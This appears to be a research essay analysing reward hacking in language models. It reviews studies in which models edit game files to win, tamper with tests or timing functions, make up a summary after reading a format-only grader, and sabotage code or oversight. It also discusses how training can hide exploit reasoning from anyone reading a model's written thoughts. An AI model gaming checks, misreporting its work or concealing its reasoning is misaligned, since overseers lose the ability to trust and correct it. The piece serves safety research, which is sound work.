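Being able to succeed honestly protects against the exploit much better. If the honest answer earned 0.9 instead of 0, the exploit would have a probability of about 7 in a million even with β at 0.05. We should therefore expect exploits to take over mainly on tasks that the model can't do honestly.

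The formula describes where perfect training would end, but real training uses only the answers the model produces. If each answer has a one in a million chance of using the exploit, the model would have to produce about 3 million answers for a 95 percent chance of trying it at least once. A run with 100,000 answers would probably never reward it. Training on a similar exploit might still make this one more likely, because the same network produces both.

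An exploit that has a probability of exactly zero before an update stays at zero, however much reward it would earn. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so their hard limits more often come from outside the model, for instance from a file they have no permission to change.

The formula gives the same rise, from one in a million to 99.8 percent, whether an exploit was rare because of a soft limit or only because it was complicated, so the rise alone doesn't show that a limit weakened.

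### Not considering an exploit, and declining it

A model that does not exploit a task may never have considered the exploit, or it may have considered the exploit and not used it. Let c be the probability that the model considers the exploit, and a the probability that it uses the exploit after considering it. The model then exploits the task at a rate of c × a. A rate of 1 percent could come from a model that considers the exploit 1 percent of the time and always uses it when it does, or from a model that always considers the exploit and uses it 1 percent of the time.

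Representational change theory is about c. People fail the tautology puzzle because the answer doesn't occur to them, not because they reject it. A norm against cheating can lower a without changing c. A low c or a low a would make exploits rarer among a model's final answers, so both count as soft limits on those answers, but only a rise in c resembles insight.

One way to separate the two is to show the model the exploit, as Malmqvist (2025) did in *Winning at All Cost*. Three reasoning models read a description of a tic-tac-toe game they were about to lose, because their opponent threatened to complete two diagonals and they could block only one. The description listed the available actions, which included editing the files that ran the game. Each model named one action, but no game was running.

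With no further instructions, all three models always made a legal move. When a system prompt told them that they always find a creative way to win, o1 chose to edit a file 63 percent of the time, o3-mini 80 percent and r1 81 percent. The description listed file editing as an option in both conditions, so the system prompt did not introduce it. The prompt could have made the models consider more of the listed options, but it could also have made them more willing to cheat or suggested that the user wanted them to.

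Another system prompt told the models never to consider a move that would lead to a loss. They then quit the game between 51 and 66 percent of the time and almost never edited a file. Since they had looked beyond the legal moves for a way to avoid losing, this suggests that they rejected editing files rather than failed to consider it. However, the models only described what they would do, and they might behave differently with real files.

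### Mental set on altered puzzles

Language models sometimes miss an option because a familiar pattern interferes, as Malek and colleagues found with the chameleon puzzle and Fascendini and colleagues found with altered riddles. A model has no reason to reject an easy correct answer, so these failures occur because it doesn't consider that answer.

This resembles mental set in people, because the obstacle seems to come from earlier exposure and depends on the wording. It is less clear that the models ever escape it as people do, because both experiments mainly compared final answers, which cannot show whether a model got stuck on the familiar solution and then dropped it.

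A better test would borrow from the research on hints. The researcher could tell some models that the puzzle differs from the well-known version and tell others to check their arithmetic. If the first hint helped much more, the familiar version had probably been restricting the models. The researcher could then give a second altered puzzle without a hint to see whether the first hint's effect carried over. Both puzzles would have to be in the same conversation, since a model normally retains nothing from a conversation afterward unless someone trains it further.

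Mental set can also make a model look more honest than it is. If someone alters a test so that the correct program fails it, a model that automatically writes the familiar program will fail the test and wrongly appear to have resisted cheating.

### Tasks that state what the user wants

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) altered tests in just this way and told the models what to do about conflicts. They took short programming problems from one existing benchmark and bugs in real software from another, and changed each task's tests to contradict the written specification. Some tasks had a single test that required a wrong answer. Others had tests that required two different results from the same code.

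The instructions told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. No program could follow the specification and pass the tests, so every pass was an exploit. The models could read and change the tests, and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Some exploits changed the tests, while others made the program behave differently during testing.

OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited 76 percent of the real-software tasks that had one wrong test, but only 2.9 percent of the short problems that had one. Inability or mental set cannot fully explain the low rate on short problems, because GPT-5 exploited 92 percent of the short problems with conflicting tests when the instructions were looser. The table shows how changes to the set-up affected results on the tasks with conflicting tests.

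| Change | Tasks | Model | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call in a human | Real software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
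| Option to call in a human | Real software | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts instead of one | Real software | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions were to write a program that followed the specification and passed every test. A model that exploited the tests under those instructions may have thought it was doing what the user wanted. The strictest instructions were to stop and report any faulty test, and not to tailor the code to pass.

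Those strict instructions also mentioned the exploit, which should have made GPT-5 more likely to consider it, much as a hint brings an overlooked move to mind in a matchstick puzzle. But GPT-5 almost stopped using the exploit on the short problems, so the instructions must have made it less likely to use the exploit once it had considered it.

Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for the results on real software. Even when strict instructions told GPT-5 what the user wanted, it still exploited more than half of the tasks with conflicting tests. An instruction may have less influence when the model also has to work through a lot of code.

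The option to call in a human made a much bigger difference to the two OpenAI models than to Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the exploits seem to have depended on the models having no acceptable way to give up. This fits the drift-penalty example, in which an exploit gains most when honest work earns nothing.

Cheating rises slightly when models get several attempts, which looks a little like the effect of an impasse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But each failure also gives the model information about the tests, and each attempt is another chance to exploit them. A researcher could check this by giving some models the same feedback at the start, without making them fail first.

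Models also use exploits of this kind outside tests designed to be impossible. According to Zhong and colleagues, the evaluation organization METR reported in 2025 that models such as o3 had interfered with the scoring of research tasks, in one case by tampering with the function that measured time.

### Gaming outside programming

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in eight settings, five of them outside programming. In one, a customer-service model had to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording a sale that did not qualify.

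In a third setting, the model received several tasks in separate files, one of which was empty, and was told that a program would loosely check the format of its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that only the format was checked, and made up a summary. Overall, Grok 4 gamed the settings most and the Claude models least.

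Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may have been ambiguous, but note that most settings had at least one model with a low rate, which suggests a model could work out the intended behaviour. Telling models to skip a task they could not solve brought the rate for the missing file below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. An explicit ban on the relevant exploit nearly eliminated false sales but had a smaller effect in the programming settings.

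They also varied how much the models could reason before acting. More reasoning could help a model find more exploits, or lead it to decide against using one. Every model exploited the settings more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with no reasoning. Both effects probably occur, and their balance depends on the model and the task.

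### Why silence proves little

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing its behavior to match. Reasoning that never mentions the intended rule or the exploit therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the rule.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was not part of any production model, according to Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to exploits became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of exploits became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of exploits that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

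If those signs track the number of exploits, then for every 100 exploits at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Someone who read only the later reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was thinking about exploits less.

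The drift penalty could also favour outputs that don't mention the exploit, even if nobody penalizes the reasoning. Suppose two outputs end in the same exploit and earn the same reward, but one contains reasoning about the exploit and the other contains only ordinary reasoning about the task. The formula multiplies both outputs' original probabilities by the same factor, so if the second was 100 times as likely as the first before training, it remains 100 times as likely afterward. This would not apply to an exploit that the model could find only by writing out how it works.

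OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, and warns that models may stop expressing it in readable words as training continues. An increase in what models write about exploits is also ambiguous. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned opportunities for exploits more often after reinforcement learning, but could not tell whether the models thought about them more or only wrote about them more.

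A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence that it considered something than that it did not. Beigi and colleagues' model wrote that its exploit did not solve the problem and then submitted the exploit anyway, which is good evidence that it represented the intended task. If it had written nothing, we would have needed other evidence, such as probes of its activations.

### Whether exploiting spreads

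If language models relax a constraint when they learn to exploit, the change should carry over to other tasks that share the constraint, as it does when people solve tautology puzzles.

Some change from training clearly carries over to other settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed their settings more, by 32 to 170 percent. Training had included mathematics and programming problems, and the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in the programming settings. But it also rose by 43 percent in the others, such as sales and customer service.

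They could not tell whether the models had learned exploits during training or a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely. Some earlier models also had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

In two 2025 experiments cited by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, other researchers trained models directly on exploits. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, used harmless tasks, while *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used programming environments from the company's real training. In both, models that learned to exploit their tasks also began to misbehave more seriously. The Anthropic models, for example, sometimes sabotaged code or the oversight of AI systems.

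Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with openly available models. They also saw misbehaviour spread, but the rates were low on all but one of their tests. How far misbehaviour spreads seems to depend on the model and the training.

When learning to fool a test does spread to other behaviour, it spreads further than we would expect from an insight. Accepting a tautology as the answer to one puzzle helps people with other puzzles that have the same kind of answer. Learning to fool a test doesn't teach a model how to sabotage a colleague's code, which it could presumably have described before training. Both behaviours disregard what the user wants, so a change in the model's willingness to act explains the spread better than a change in the options it considers.

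### What permission changes

Researchers could test this explanation by training two models on the same exploit and telling only one of them that the exploit is allowed. If training works by making the model consider new options, both models should consider them afterwards, and permission should make little difference. If training works by weakening a norm, permission should matter a great deal. Using a permitted exploit does not break the norm, so it should do less to weaken it, just as people who bluff in poker do not usually conclude that they may lie to their friends.

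Researchers call this kind of permission "inoculation prompting". MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced the spread of misbehaviour, as one would expect from the weakened norm. Golechha and colleagues did not reproduce this result. In their experiment, the prompt that asked the model to exploit the task led to the most misbehaviour on average. But when a reader asked about the discrepancy, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

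Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the benefit of permission can be less complete than it seems. They trained models on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or telling obvious lies, with prompts that presented it as acceptable. Although these behaviours were not exploits, the prompts gave the same kind of permission. The misbehaviour did not spread to ordinary questions, but it returned when the question came with a prompt resembling the one used in training.

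The resemblance could be superficial. Harmless prompts with a similar form brought the misbehaviour back, and so did prompts with the opposite meaning. If the models had learned only that the behaviour was fine with permission, a prompt that withheld permission should not have triggered it. They seem to have partly learned to associate the behaviour with a certain kind of prompt. Training the models on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced this problem, but neither method eliminated it.

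The same thing happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones and gave no permission. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. A researcher who tests only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the transfer.

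### A relaxed constraint or a weakened norm

A weakened or overridden norm better explains most of these exploits. Models exploited tasks after reading what the user wanted, often stopped when offered an alternative, and sometimes went on to misbehave in tasks that didn't share the original exploit. All of this could happen even if the models had always been able to think of the exploit.

Constraint relaxation may still explain some cases. An intricate exploit might be almost absent from a model's early reasoning, and repeated failure in training might make unusual approaches more common before any of them has earned a reward. That process would be much closer to human insight than one in which the exploit appeared in the model's reasoning from the start and the model became more likely to use it.

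A model might also have come to treat passing the tests as what the user wants, after training on thousands of programming problems that rewarded only that. It would then be pursuing a different goal, not breaking a norm or relaxing a constraint on how to reach the same one. Clearer instructions had a strong effect on the short problems, which fits this explanation, but the results on real software fit it less well.

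To tell these cases apart, researchers could save copies of a model throughout training and ask each one about the same new task. Each copy would list the ways to pass the tests, then say which ones the user would accept and which one it would use. If the list grew, the model had probably started to consider more options. If only the answer about the user changed, it had reinterpreted the task. If only its own choice changed, its norm had weakened.

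The questions would themselves draw attention to exploits, so the researchers would also need to watch what each copy does when nobody asks.
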